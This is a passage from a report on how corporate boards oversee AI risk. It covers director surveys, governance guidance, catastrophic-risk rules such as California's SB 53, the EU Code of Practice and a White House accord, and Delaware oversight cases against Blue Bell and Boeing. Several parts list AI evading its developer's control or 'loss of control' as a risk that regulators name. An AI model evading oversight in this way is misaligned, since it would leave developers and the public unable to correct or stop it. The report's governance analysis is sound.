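Public data on who briefs the board about AI, what measures directors receive and whether incidents reach them are harder to find, partly because NACD keeps its detailed results for members. Its published findings suggest a weakness in how concerns are escalated to boards. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* describes gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need, and reports that directors want more forward-looking reports on emerging trends. The analyst's warning at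 the DNA company would belong in such a report.

### Which AI risks the surveys offer

The insurance broker Willis (WTW) surveyed 975 directors, officers and risk managers about the risks they face. *Geopolitical and AI-related risks among top concerns for directors and officers worldwide* (2026) reports that 56 percent of them rated AI a very or extremely important risk, up five percentage points in a year. In North America, 71 percent did.

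| Survey | Who answered | Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD, June 2026 | 132 directors of US public companies | Top issues for the next quarter | AI, as a single item (65%) |
| Willis, published June 2026 | 975 directors, officers and risk managers worldwide | Main concerns about AI | Errors and misinformation (50%), fraud and social engineering (40%), failure to adopt AI (38%) |
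| The Conference Board, published April 2026 | 130 executives, mostly at US public companies | AI risks most significant to their company | Cybersecurity (58%), privacy (33%), operations (28%), legal liability (27%) |

NACD's survey has a single option for AI, so a director who fears that AI will help someone start a pandemic would choose the same answer as one who wants a better chatbot. The other options include cybersecurity, competition for talent and "technological change (apart from AI)", but no separate option covers loss of control, mass harm or the collapse of an industry. The share of directors choosing AI could therefore rise from 27 to 65 percent even if no more of them were thinking about these risks.

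The Willis and Conference Board surveys divide AI into several risks, but none of the top answers is a catastrophe. Even "failure to adopt AI" refers to a company being slow to change rather than its market disappearing.

The executives' answers to the Conference Board also varied with the question. When it asked about the economy, three-quarters of the same executives expected large-scale disruption to employment, 41 percent expected AI to worsen inequality, and 80 percent expected lasting gains in productivity. Most of these executives therefore expect something close to a transformative scenario, yet cybersecurity leads their list of risks to the company. They may believe their own businesses will come through the disruption well, or perhaps nobody asked them whether it could destroy those businesses.

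NACD comes closest to asking boards about this. It found that fewer than half had reviewed how AI, other new technologies and the resulting workforce changes would affect their plans for staff and skills. A board could complete that review without considering whether customers would still buy what the company sells.

Adding catastrophe to the answer lists would show how many respondents worry about it, but not how likely it is. Respondents can underrate even risks that are already producing lawsuits. *Cyber and Health and Safety Lead D&O Concerns* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that few respondents to WTW's survey worried about overstating what their company's AI can do. Yet AI-related cases made up about 8 percent of US securities lawsuits filed in 2025, and overstatement was among the typical allegations. If few respondents chose catastrophe, which has never occurred, that would be weak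 evidence that the risk is small.

### The Global Risks survey

The World Economic Forum asks people to look further ahead. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey that 1,302 people answered at least part of between August 12 and September 22, 2025. Only 38 percent came from business, and most of the rest were academics, officials and people from civil society. The survey listed 33 global risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Between March and June 2025, the Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about a similar list of 34 risks to their own countries.

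| Who answered | Question | Period | Rank of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global experts | Which one risk is most likely to cause a global crisis? | 2026 | 8th |
| Global experts | How severe is each risk? | Two years | 30th |
| Global experts | How severe is each risk? | Ten years | 5th |
| US business leaders | Which five risks most threaten the country? | Two years | 4th |
| German business leaders | Which five risks most threaten the country? | Two years | 1st |

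Harm from AI rises further between the two-year and ten-year lists than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see this harm as fairly distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. The second explanation is plausible because the survey options overlap. Someone who fears an AI-designed pathogen could give biological weapons a high score, and someone who fears mass job losses could do the same for unemployment, which the Forum defines to include displacement by automation.

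The AI option covers any negative consequence of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. A biased hiring tool and human extinction both fit that definition, so its fifth place could reflect concern about either. Respondents could nominate other risks, but the rankings include only the 33 that the Forum chose.

Respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from one to seven, and the Forum averaged their scores. That wording is ambiguous for rare catastrophes. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would kill billions but probably won't happen could reasonably give it a seven or a one. Averaging also hides the concern of a worried minority. If a tenth of respondents gave AI a seven and everyone else gave it a three, its average would be 3.4, and it would rank below a risk that everyone scored four. For the question about 2026, respondents chose risks instead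 of scoring them, so a small group could raise a risk's rank. AI came eighth with 4 percent of the choices, or roughly 50 people.

Over two years, American business leaders ranked AI fourth and global experts ranked it 30th, but the business leaders were asked about threats to a country and the experts about severity worldwide. Opinion also varies by country, and AI did not make the top five in Britain. A board could cite the 30th place to dismiss AI risk or the fifth to justify acting on it, but it would learn little about a catastrophic scenario from either ranking.

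The Forum is much more direct in its text than in its questionnaire. It calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat to societies" and describes how power could shift gradually from people to machines over the next decade, even without a sudden leap in capability. It also warns that small groups might use AI to design biological weapons. The Forum's staff wrote these passages with help from outside experts, so the passages show that an organization close to big business takes such scenarios seriously, but not that the survey's respondents agree.

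### How well boards understand AI

In the Conference Board's survey, 23 percent of executives called their board highly fluent in AI, 51 percent called it moderately fluent, and 25 percent said it had low or no fluency. The ratings come from executives rather than the directors themselves. The survey covered 130 executives, so the share of similar executives who would give the top rating could easily be anywhere from 16 to 30 percent.

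In Willis's survey, 55 percent of respondents thought board members had the skills and knowledge to oversee the introduction of AI effectively. In PwC's *Caribbean Corporate Governance Survey 2026* (2026), 41 percent of directors in Bermuda strongly agreed that their board had the skills to oversee AI strategy. The percentages aren't comparable, because being "highly fluent" is a higher standard than having the necessary skills, and only the Bermuda figure comes from directors alone.

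All three ratings are far above 2.7 percent, the share of S&P 500 directors whose AI expertise is disclosed by their companies. Both can be accurate, since a board can be fluent in AI without having an expert. But none of the surveys tested what directors know. Executives may call a board fluent because it asks good questions about costs and suppliers, even if no one has checked whether it would understand a report that a model had evaded its developer's controls.

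Companies have modest plans to improve their boards' knowledge of AI. In the Conference Board's survey, 26 percent of executives expected their company to focus on educating the board or improving its AI skills, and 21 percent planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise.

Directors can also overrate how well their company works. In a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer (Fortune, 2026), every director considered the senior executives a cohesive team, but only 66 percent of the executives agreed. Every director also believed that the team turned its decisions into clear priorities, compared with 78 percent of executives. A director who thinks that management works smoothly has little reason to ask whether a warning failed to reach the board.

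Surveying executives about the board avoids having directors grade themselves, but executives have their own reasons to rate it kindly or harshly. PwC and the Conference Board survey more than 500 executives a year. PwC's *Board effectiveness* reports that executives' confidence in boards has risen, but lists how quickly boards adapt to emerging risks among the areas for improvement.

### Who answers and who pays

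Most of these surveys rely on people who choose to take part. Reed Smith's *What risks are keeping boards up at night?* openly invites readers to take WTW's survey, which the law firm helps to run. It welcomes several replies from the same company, so 975 replies could come from considerably fewer companies. It also invites in-house lawyers and risk managers, whose answers may differ from those of directors. People who join a directors' association or volunteer for a survey on risk probably think about governance more than their colleagues do, which would make boards look more attentive than they are. Changes in a survey's results over time are more reliable than its results in any single year, provided that the same kinds of people keep answering.

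The surveys also drew respondents from different kinds of companies. In WTW's survey, 36 percent came from companies with less than $50 million in annual revenue. In NACD's 2026 annual survey, 70 percent came from companies with at least $1 billion, and only 9 percent worked in information technology or communications. Even if a few directors of AI developers replied, their answers would have little effect on the totals, so the surveys are evidence about companies that use AI.

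Several sponsors sell a remedy for the problem that they report:

- WTW sells insurance for directors and officers. Ruiz (2026), in *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026*, links AI risk to boards' lack of skills and "insurance readiness".
- Diligent sells governance software with AI features. The title of its press release, *Boards Double Down on Scenario Planning, but 90% Lack AI Tools*, presents the absence of such tools as the problem.
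- Protiviti sells consulting. It reports that companies whose boards regularly discuss AI earn higher returns on it, but companies that have invested heavily in AI would have more to discuss and perhaps more to gain.

Sponsorship probably influences which questions surveys ask more than it influences the accuracy of their results. WTW's *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report* (2026), for example, credits its new questions to businesses within WTW and Reed Smith. An insurer, software company or consultancy has little commercial reason to ask about a disaster that its products could not prevent or pay for.

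### Asking about extreme risk directly

Scenario planning is a natural time for directors to consider a catastrophe. Corporate Board Member (2026), a publication for directors, surveyed more than 200 directors of US public companies with Diligent in the fall of 2025, and 84 percent had significantly changed their approach to scenario planning. Their crisis plans concentrated on cyberattacks (63 percent), economic shocks (58 percent) and changes in regulation (56 percent), according to BriefGlance's *Boardroom Scenario Planning Overwhelmed as AI Adoption Lags*. An economic shock could include a sudden AI transformation, but most directors would probably think first of a recession.

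*How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) cites a finding that 49 percent of directors are reviewing which board decisions people should continue to lead as AI improves. The figure comes from Board Intelligence, the governance company where Jørgensen works. The question concerns human control only over the board's own decisions, so a director could answer it without considering whether people might lose control of AI systems elsewhere.

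The Forum came closest to asking risk officers about extreme scenarios. Its report, which discusses loss of control, drew on interviews and workshops with experts between May and November 2025, including its community of chief risk officers. But the report combines the risk officers' views with those of academics and officials, so readers can't tell what the risk officers thought.

The published results of these surveys include no question that directly asks directors or risk officers about an AI catastrophe. Other researchers may have asked about one, and companies may do so in private. To study the subject directly, researchers would describe a specific event, such as a customer using the company's AI to make a pathogen. They would then ask whether the board had discussed anything like it in the past year, who had raised it and what the company had changed as a result.

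## What governance guidance and new rules ask of boards

Directors' associations, accounting firms and investors have published guidance on AI, but little of it helps directors with the risk of a catastrophe. Most of it is for companies that use AI and covers strategy, data, suppliers and skills. Some of it discusses transformative scenarios, usually in terms of competition. California, New York and the European Union have rules that name mass harm or loss of control, but these rules bind only a few AI developers, and most of the duties apply to the company rather than its directors.

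### Guidance from before ChatGPT

The guidance best suited to rare disasters dates from 2018 and is not mainly about AI. It came from a commission of American directors and governance experts that studied "disruptive risks", which NACD (2018) defined as those with a severe and often sudden effect on a company's revenue, profitability, competitive position or reputation. In a poll that March, nearly half of directors said their board's tendency to focus on known risks was a significant obstacle to overseeing unusual ones. Fewer than 20 percent were very or extremely confident that management could deal with such risks.

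*Guidelines for Scenario Analysis of Disruptive Risks*, by the risk consultant and commission member Lam (2018), explains why ordinary reports miss these events. Companies' financial models commonly measure losses within a 95 or 99 percent confidence level. An event with much less than a 1 percent chance falls outside that range, so the board may never see it in a report even if it could destroy the company.

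Lam describes how one public company dealt with the problem:

- Staff identified five scenarios that could destroy the company, including a technology that would remake the industry's supply chain, and five that could greatly increase its value.
- Staff, executives and directors examined the scenarios in three half-day workshops, the last of them with the board.
- For each scenario, the board and management chose a few early-warning indicators. They agreed on the levels at which the company would keep watching, investigate or consider taking action.
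- Managers prepared options in advance and put the indicators into the board's quarterly reports.

Within six months, the company left one of its main lines of business because one of the scenarios was coming true. Accounts of a scenario changing a decision are rare, but this one concerns one unnamed company and comes from a consultant who works in the field.

The method would suit an accounting firm worried about losing clients to AI, because the loss would probably show up in prices and orders before it threatened the firm's survival. It is less suited to catastrophic losses, for which Lam recommends insurance, contingency plans and steps to protect the company's reputation. These help a company survive a disaster, but an AI developer would also need a plan to prevent one.

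Guidance on AI itself in those years was mostly about ethics and organization. The World Economic Forum's 2020 toolkit, *Empowering AI Leadership*, has 13 modules on subjects such as brand, competition, cybersecurity, ethics, risk and audit. None is specifically about catastrophe. A board worried about its business model could start with the modules on competition and the operating model. The governance module is meant to help directors decide which committees and executives should be responsible for AI.

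*Does your board have an ethical AI toolkit*, a summary by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, repeats the toolkit's warning that companies that neglect AI ethics could lose clients, partners and employees and face legal consequences. These are all harms to the company. But the toolkit also recommends that boards protect whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal in a catastrophe, since an employee may be the first to see the danger.

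### Guidance since ChatGPT

NACD's *2024 Blue Ribbon Commission Report* on technology observes that many companies "feel a loss of control" over the speed of technological change. NACD means that companies are too slow to seize new opportunities, fear new competitors and may be unprepared for technology risks, some of them "devastating". It is not referring to AI systems that escape human control.

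Kenny and Denzel (2024), in *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, set out the commission's ten recommendations. Several would help with a transformative scenario. They advise boards to test the assumptions behind the company's strategy, use scenario planning, and hold "blue sky" conversations about new technologies more than once a year. The longest planning period Kenny and Denzel mention is three to five years, which is longer than many budgets cover but could still be too short for a company that has to change its whole business.

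The commission also points out that spending thresholds are a poor way to decide which technology projects a board should review, because a pilot may fall far below the threshold and still carry a serious risk. At the hypothetical DNA company, for example, switching on an AI system to approve orders might cost $50,000, while a $5 million warehouse would automatically go to the board. Kenny and Denzel suggest giving more weight to strategic, operational, reputational and legal considerations. A board could apply this advice by requiring its approval for any product that might contribute to mass harm, though the commission does not go that far.

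Several commissioners stressed that avoiding all technology risk is itself a risk. The World Economic Forum article *Technology trends that show why business leaders must embrace risk* (2025) cites the NACD report for the stronger claim that the greatest technology risk today is not taking risks. That may be sound advice for a retailer with outdated software, but it could be badly wrong for an AI developer deciding whether to release a model that its own staff consider dangerous.

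*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) is NACD's most detailed guide to AI. It divides the board's work into strategy, capital spending, risk, and the skills of directors and staff. It advises boards to add AI to enterprise risk management and committee charters, and to consider asking for reports every month, or even every two weeks, because quarterly meetings may be too infrequent. It also warns against "circular governance", in which the people being supervised set the terms of their own supervision. At the DNA company, this would happen if the head of screening decided what the board learned about screening.

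In the guide, Sandlin and colleagues write that AI raises the risk of a broad fall in demand for labor, and they tell boards to plan for a shortage of future leaders if entry-level jobs disappear. They also report that only 23 percent of boards in a survey of 211 respondents had assessed how AI might disrupt their company's strategy or long-term viability. Most boards in the survey had therefore not taken the first step even on economic disruption, the scenario directors are best placed to consider.

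The guide's advice on risk is much narrower. It suggests that boards track the number of outside AI tools in use, the number of unauthorized tools that audits find, and the company's spending on its largest AI suppliers. One of its examples of good training is a simulated lawsuit over AI discrimination. The guide contains no scenario in which AI causes mass deaths or escapes human control. Its advice to evaluate AI risk "in economic terms" would also leave out most of the harm from such an event, because people outside the company would bear it.

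Later guidance for directors covers much the same ground. KPMG and INSEAD's *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026) has chapters on long-term value, security, the workforce, trustworthy AI and the work of the board. AICD's 2024 guide is also for organizations that deploy AI.

The clearest instruction about catastrophic risk is in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations in general that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It advises organizations to safely stop developing or deploying an AI system if "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks sufficiently. NIST lists the board among those responsible for AI governance but does not explain how directors should make sure someone would actually stop the system. A board following this advice would have to decide who has the authority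 to stop the system, what evidence would be enough, and whether that person could act without waiting for the next board meeting.

In 2018, NACD asked directors to imagine events that could destroy their company, but treated AI as a background topic. Its guidance since 2022 says far more about AI and less about extreme events, partly because the 2018 commission was studying disruption, while the later guides are about using technology well. Directors could combine the two approaches by using Lam's workshops to examine AI scenarios.

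### What investors ask for

Investors mainly want to know who on the board is responsible for AI and how well informed those directors are. According to EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*, they ask which committees oversee AI, which managers brief the board and how often, and whether directors hear from independent experts. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 65 percent of US investors wanted companies to explain clearly what part the board plays in supervising AI and its ethics. Almost half wanted that responsibility written into charters or similar documents (Morrison, 2026, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*).

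Those views did not lead to votes for the 2026 proposal on Alphabet's audit committee charter. Investors may prefer to raise the subject privately. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) describes companies that discussed AI with their largest shareholders and then changed their policies.

Glass Lewis added AI oversight to its US voting policy for 2025 meetings. It expects boards to understand the material risks from their company's use or development of AI and take steps to reduce them. But it generally doesn't recommend votes against directors for weak AI oversight unless there has been a material incident. If poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, it examines who was responsible and how the board responded, and it may recommend voting against the directors responsible.

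The policy does not mention catastrophic scenarios and would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Shareholders gain little by voting out a director after a disaster has killed thousands of people. The policy also might not cover a near miss. If a developer's model gave someone working instructions for a weapon and the person then lost interest, shareholders would have suffered no harm, even though the board would have strong reason to act. The policy may also lose influence, because in 2027 Glass Lewis plans to stop giving all its clients the same standard voting recommendations.

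### Rules that name extreme harm

The main rules on catastrophic AI risk apply to companies that train very large models, not to those that use them. Two of the thresholds depend on the number of computing operations used in training.

| Rule | Companies it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Role for directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 | Receive employees' safety concerns at least every quarter |
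| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | No specific task |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers that offer the most capable models in the EU, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | The act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; the code is voluntary | Oversee systemic risk, normally through a board committee |
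| White House Accord | Its six signatories | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31 | Set up an independent committee that receives reports and makes sure problems are fixed |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

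This definition covers events much smaller than what most people would call a catastrophe. That makes it more useful to a board, because directors can ask whether a model could help someone injure 51 people without agreeing on the odds of human extinction. But the definition leaves out transformative scenarios. If AI put a million accountants out of work, the lost wages would far exceed $1 billion, but they wouldn't count because they aren't property damage from a single incident.

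SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, as well as the governance practices that ensure staff carry out the plan. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold.

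The law's section on whistleblowers contains its most direct provision for directors. A large developer must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report a danger. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Directors therefore get information that does not depend on what managers choose to include in the board papers. A warning like the DNA analyst's would reach the board without a likelihood score. However, the law does not cover the DNA company, because it only uses AI.

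New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Before it took effect, legislators amended it to follow California's definition closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors.

The EU's Code of Practice gives the most detail on how a company should organize itself. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must assess four systemic risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

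Signatories also agree to divide responsibility for these risks among different people. The supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the process. A company can normally meet this requirement by assigning oversight to a committee. Named executives manage the risks. Another executive supports and monitors that work and should not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Internal or external reviewers tell the supervisory body whether the safeguards are adequate. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

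This separation of duties addresses the problem that Sandlin and colleagues call circular governance, and it goes well beyond what most ordinary companies describe in their proxy statements and charters. However, the code does not require the committee to approve a model before a company releases it.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just machines far more capable than people, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

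The two-page accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees this work, receives reports from the staff and both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

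On paper, the accord gives directors more than the California law does. They would hear from the people who run the controls and from outsiders who test them, so a manager could not easily keep bad news from the board. Directors are also expected to make sure the company fixes each problem, not just "review" the subject.

The September document set no dates. On December 3, the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the companies, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

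- By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company could meet every deadline before its auditor had found anything, because the audit has no required end date. The auditor might start work on December 31 and the committee might meet 31 days later. That first meeting would show that the committee exists but give it little to judge, so later meetings would be a much better test of its oversight.

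The accord is also voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text leaves open the possibility of governments later writing the measures into law. For now, a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but no fine under the accord.

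### Rules for companies that use AI

For ordinary American companies, the SEC still relies on its general disclosure rules, not an AI-specific one. The Pomerantz Monitor considers an AI rule unlikely, given the Trump administration's support for AI innovation. Latham & Watkins tells directors that the SEC expects companies to give company-specific, verifiable descriptions of AI without exaggerating what their systems can do.

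In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' interests but can't make rules, recommended that companies explain what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and disclose how their boards oversee its use, if they do. It also recommended that they report how they use AI and any material effects on their operations and customers. SEC chairman Atkins argued that the existing principles were enough.

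The recommendation would show investors which boards have a process for AI, but it doesn't mention catastrophe. It would also let each company define AI for itself. Differing definitions already make it hard for researchers to count AI disclosures, and the recommendation would show how those definitions differ but wouldn't standardize them.

The UK Corporate Governance Code now calls for a stronger statement from directors about their company's controls. Under Provision 29, boards should declare whether the company's material controls were effective on the last day of the financial year, and describe any that were not and what the company is doing about them. Each board decides which controls are material. Guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the code, gives controls over new technologies such as AI as an example. The provision applies to financial years beginning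 on or after January 1, 2026, so the first reports under it will mostly appear in early 2027.

If the DNA company had its main listing in London, its board might decide that its screening system was a material control. The directors would then have to declare that it worked, and they would probably want someone to test it first. But if no director had thought of customers who split up dangerous sequences, the test might not cover them, and the board could honestly declare the system effective.

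Provision 29 is less useful for the accounting firm, because all of the firm's controls could work perfectly in the year before its clients left. Boards have to address that risk in their statement of principal risks and in their strategy.

### Should boards face further mandates?

Supporters of further mandates argue that voluntary disclosure is hard to compare. One company names a committee, another describes its ethical principles and a third writes nothing, so investors can't tell which board has done the most work. A short rule could require every company to disclose which directors oversee AI, how often they receive reports and which incidents staff must report to them immediately.

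They also argue that a mandate forces boards to pay attention. Cybersecurity is the best precedent. The SEC requires companies to disclose how their boards oversee it, and in EY's study, far more companies described how often directors received reports on cybersecurity than on AI. A company that has to disclose how its board is briefed will usually make sure the briefings happen, though that doesn't guarantee directors pay attention to them.

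Critics reply that companies would respond to a new rule with boilerplate. Some evidence supports them, since the total number of AI risk factors has grown much faster than the number of detailed ones. The Pomerantz Monitor notes that unchanging text may mean a company is describing as a risk something that has already happened. The threat of lawsuits would push companies both toward detail and away from it, as it does with risk factors. Some directors might prefer not to receive an alarming report in writing.

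Another objection is that mandates draw part-time directors into management. Drexel LeBow's *2026 Directors Dialogue Digest* (2026) compares a board to an aircraft at 30,000 feet, which must sometimes descend into detail without entering management's "no-fly" zone. The White House Accord's requirement that a committee make sure problems are fixed comes close to giving directors management's work. If an auditor found a hundred faults in a model, directors could not sensibly supervise a hundred repairs. Boards could avoid this by following Kenny and Denzel's advice to settle in advance which decisions belong to them. A committee could leave the repairs to engineers but require its own approval before the company released a model with a serious fault still unfixed.

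The balance of these arguments differs between the two groups of companies. If all of the nearly 6,000 companies that file on the SEC's domestic forms had to discuss AI catastrophe for one hour a year, boards of ten would spend about 60,000 director-hours on it. Most boards could do little to prevent one, and many would ask a law firm to write a paragraph for them to publish. They would benefit more from spending the hour on whether AI could take away their customers. For an AI developer, an hour is very little time compared with what is at stake, and its directors can act on what they learn. Mistakes by developers' boards would also do the most harm to people who own no shares in the company, so the case for leaving the matter to investors is weakest for these companies.

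## What court cases reveal about boardroom oversight

Lawsuits can show what directors read and discussed, while filings, surveys and guidance show what companies and directors tell outsiders about their work. When a disaster costs shareholders money, some sue the board, and judges then quote from minutes and board papers that would otherwise have stayed private.

The leading cases concern ice cream, airplanes and mortgages, but courts would probably apply the same rules to a board after an AI disaster. The cases show how directors can remain unaware of a danger that managers know about.

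### How shareholders obtain board papers

More than half of large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, and Delaware law governs their directors' duties wherever the companies do business. Section 220 of its corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records if they act in good faith and have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, shareholders can now obtain records including the minutes and materials of the board and its committees.

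Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Courts had sometimes let shareholders read emails when the formal papers were not enough, according to another article on Mondaq, but the amended law limits "books and records" to a list of mostly formal documents. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) describes the change as a way to curtail broad inspections.

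The change makes it harder to trace a warning that never reached the board. At the DNA company, the minutes would show that directors never discussed customers who split up dangerous sequences. Only emails or internal forms would show that an analyst had reported the problem and that a manager had left it out.

Shareholders need the Section 220 records early, because a court normally won't order wider disclosure until a suit has survived the directors' motion to dismiss. In one case against Boeing, the judge held that shareholders had to rely on those records alone at that stage, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*. Gaps in the records can hurt the directors. In an earlier Boeing ruling quoted by the law firm Weil (2021), the court found it reasonable to infer that helpful information missing from the records "does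 not exist".

In light of these cases, lawyers tell boards to document their safety work. Minutes are therefore better evidence of oversight than a proxy statement, but a well-advised board writes them knowing that a judge may read them.

### The Caremark duty

Lawyers call the duty of oversight the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Delaware case about a health care company. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed it ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors can breach it in two ways:

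- **No reporting system.** They make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board.
- **Ignored warnings.** They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by disregarding a clear sign that the company is breaking the law.

Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even severe carelessness isn't enough. In *Stone*, a bank paid $50 million because its employees had failed to comply with a federal law on bank secrecy. The shareholders still lost, because the board had put procedures in place and received regular reports. General Motors' directors won a similar case after customers had died. The company had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the shareholders argued that it should have had a better one.

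Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. They can go ahead without the board only if they persuade the court that most directors could not decide impartially, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to people injured in the disaster.

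Judges have repeatedly said that a claim that directors failed in their oversight duties is possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. *2024 Caremark Developments*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes courts as more receptive in recent years, but very few cases reach trial. Writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman describes the July 2025 trial of an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers as perhaps the first such trial to involve a public company director. The parties settled on the second day. Almost everything courts have written about board oversight therefore comes from rulings on whether a case may proceed, in which judges must assume that the shareholders' specific allegations are true.

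### Blue Bell's minutes

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made little besides ice cream. In early 2015, listeria in its products caused an outbreak in which three people died. The company recalled all its products, temporarily closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder obtained the board's records and sued.

Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in the case, compares what managers allegedly knew with what the minutes contain.

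| Date | What managers knew | What the minutes of the board's meeting contain |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory had reported two positive listeria results in the past ten days | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three tests for other bacteria far above the legal limit | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from a Texas environmental agency |
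| September 2014 | Listeria tests kept coming back positive, with ten over the whole year | A recent sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Texas health officials had reported listeria in Blue Bell samples six days earlier | Nothing about listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The board's first discussion of the problem, with more information expected in "days or weeks" |
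| March 25, 2015 | Officials suspected that the ice cream had infected people in Kansas | A resolution supporting the chief executive, managers and employees |

Managers told the board good news about sanitation but not bad news. The executive who told the directors that the audit had gone well was one of the two people in charge of the plants. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety. It also had no rule about which test results managers had to report, so they could leave out the listeria tests without breaking any instruction.

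The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals, hired auditors and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly told them about operations. The court replied that those steps showed that managers followed standard rules, but not that the board monitored food safety. Managers at any company will discuss operations at a board meeting, so the oversight duty would mean nothing if that were enough to meet it. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold a single product, and let the case proceed.

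Listeria is a common and well-known hazard in food plants, and Blue Bell had two years of test results, yet the warning did not reach its board. A warning about something that has never happened could fail to reach a board even more easily.

### Two cases against Boeing

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued, and *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) held that they had adequately alleged both kinds of Caremark breach.

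Unlike Blue Bell, Boeing had an elaborate system for overseeing risk. Its board had five standing committees, and the Audit Committee reviewed how the company assessed and managed risk. But none of the committees' charters mentioned airplane safety. Neither the Audit Committee's yearly updates on compliance risk nor the board's discussions of the audit plans in 2014 and 2017 covered it. According to the court's account of the complaint, the Audit Committee never mentioned "safety" from the development of the 737 MAX until regulators grounded the plane in 2019.

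At Boeing, safety information went to managers. The chief engineer, who was responsible for product safety, reported to the chief executive. The head of ethics and compliance reported to the Audit Committee, but the committee focused on financial risks and never asked for a presentation on the 737 MAX's safety. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. An audit committee that oversees AI could also focus on financial risks and neglect safety.

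The claim about ignored warnings concerned the five months between the crashes. According to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, the court found that shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board disregarded signs of a safety problem after the first crash. An AI catastrophe might not have a smaller disaster of the same kind before it. Shareholders would then have to find the warning in test results or staff complaints.

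The parties settled for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and a set of reforms. The board created an Aerospace Safety Committee, and Boeing promised that at least three directors would have experience in aviation, engineering or safety.

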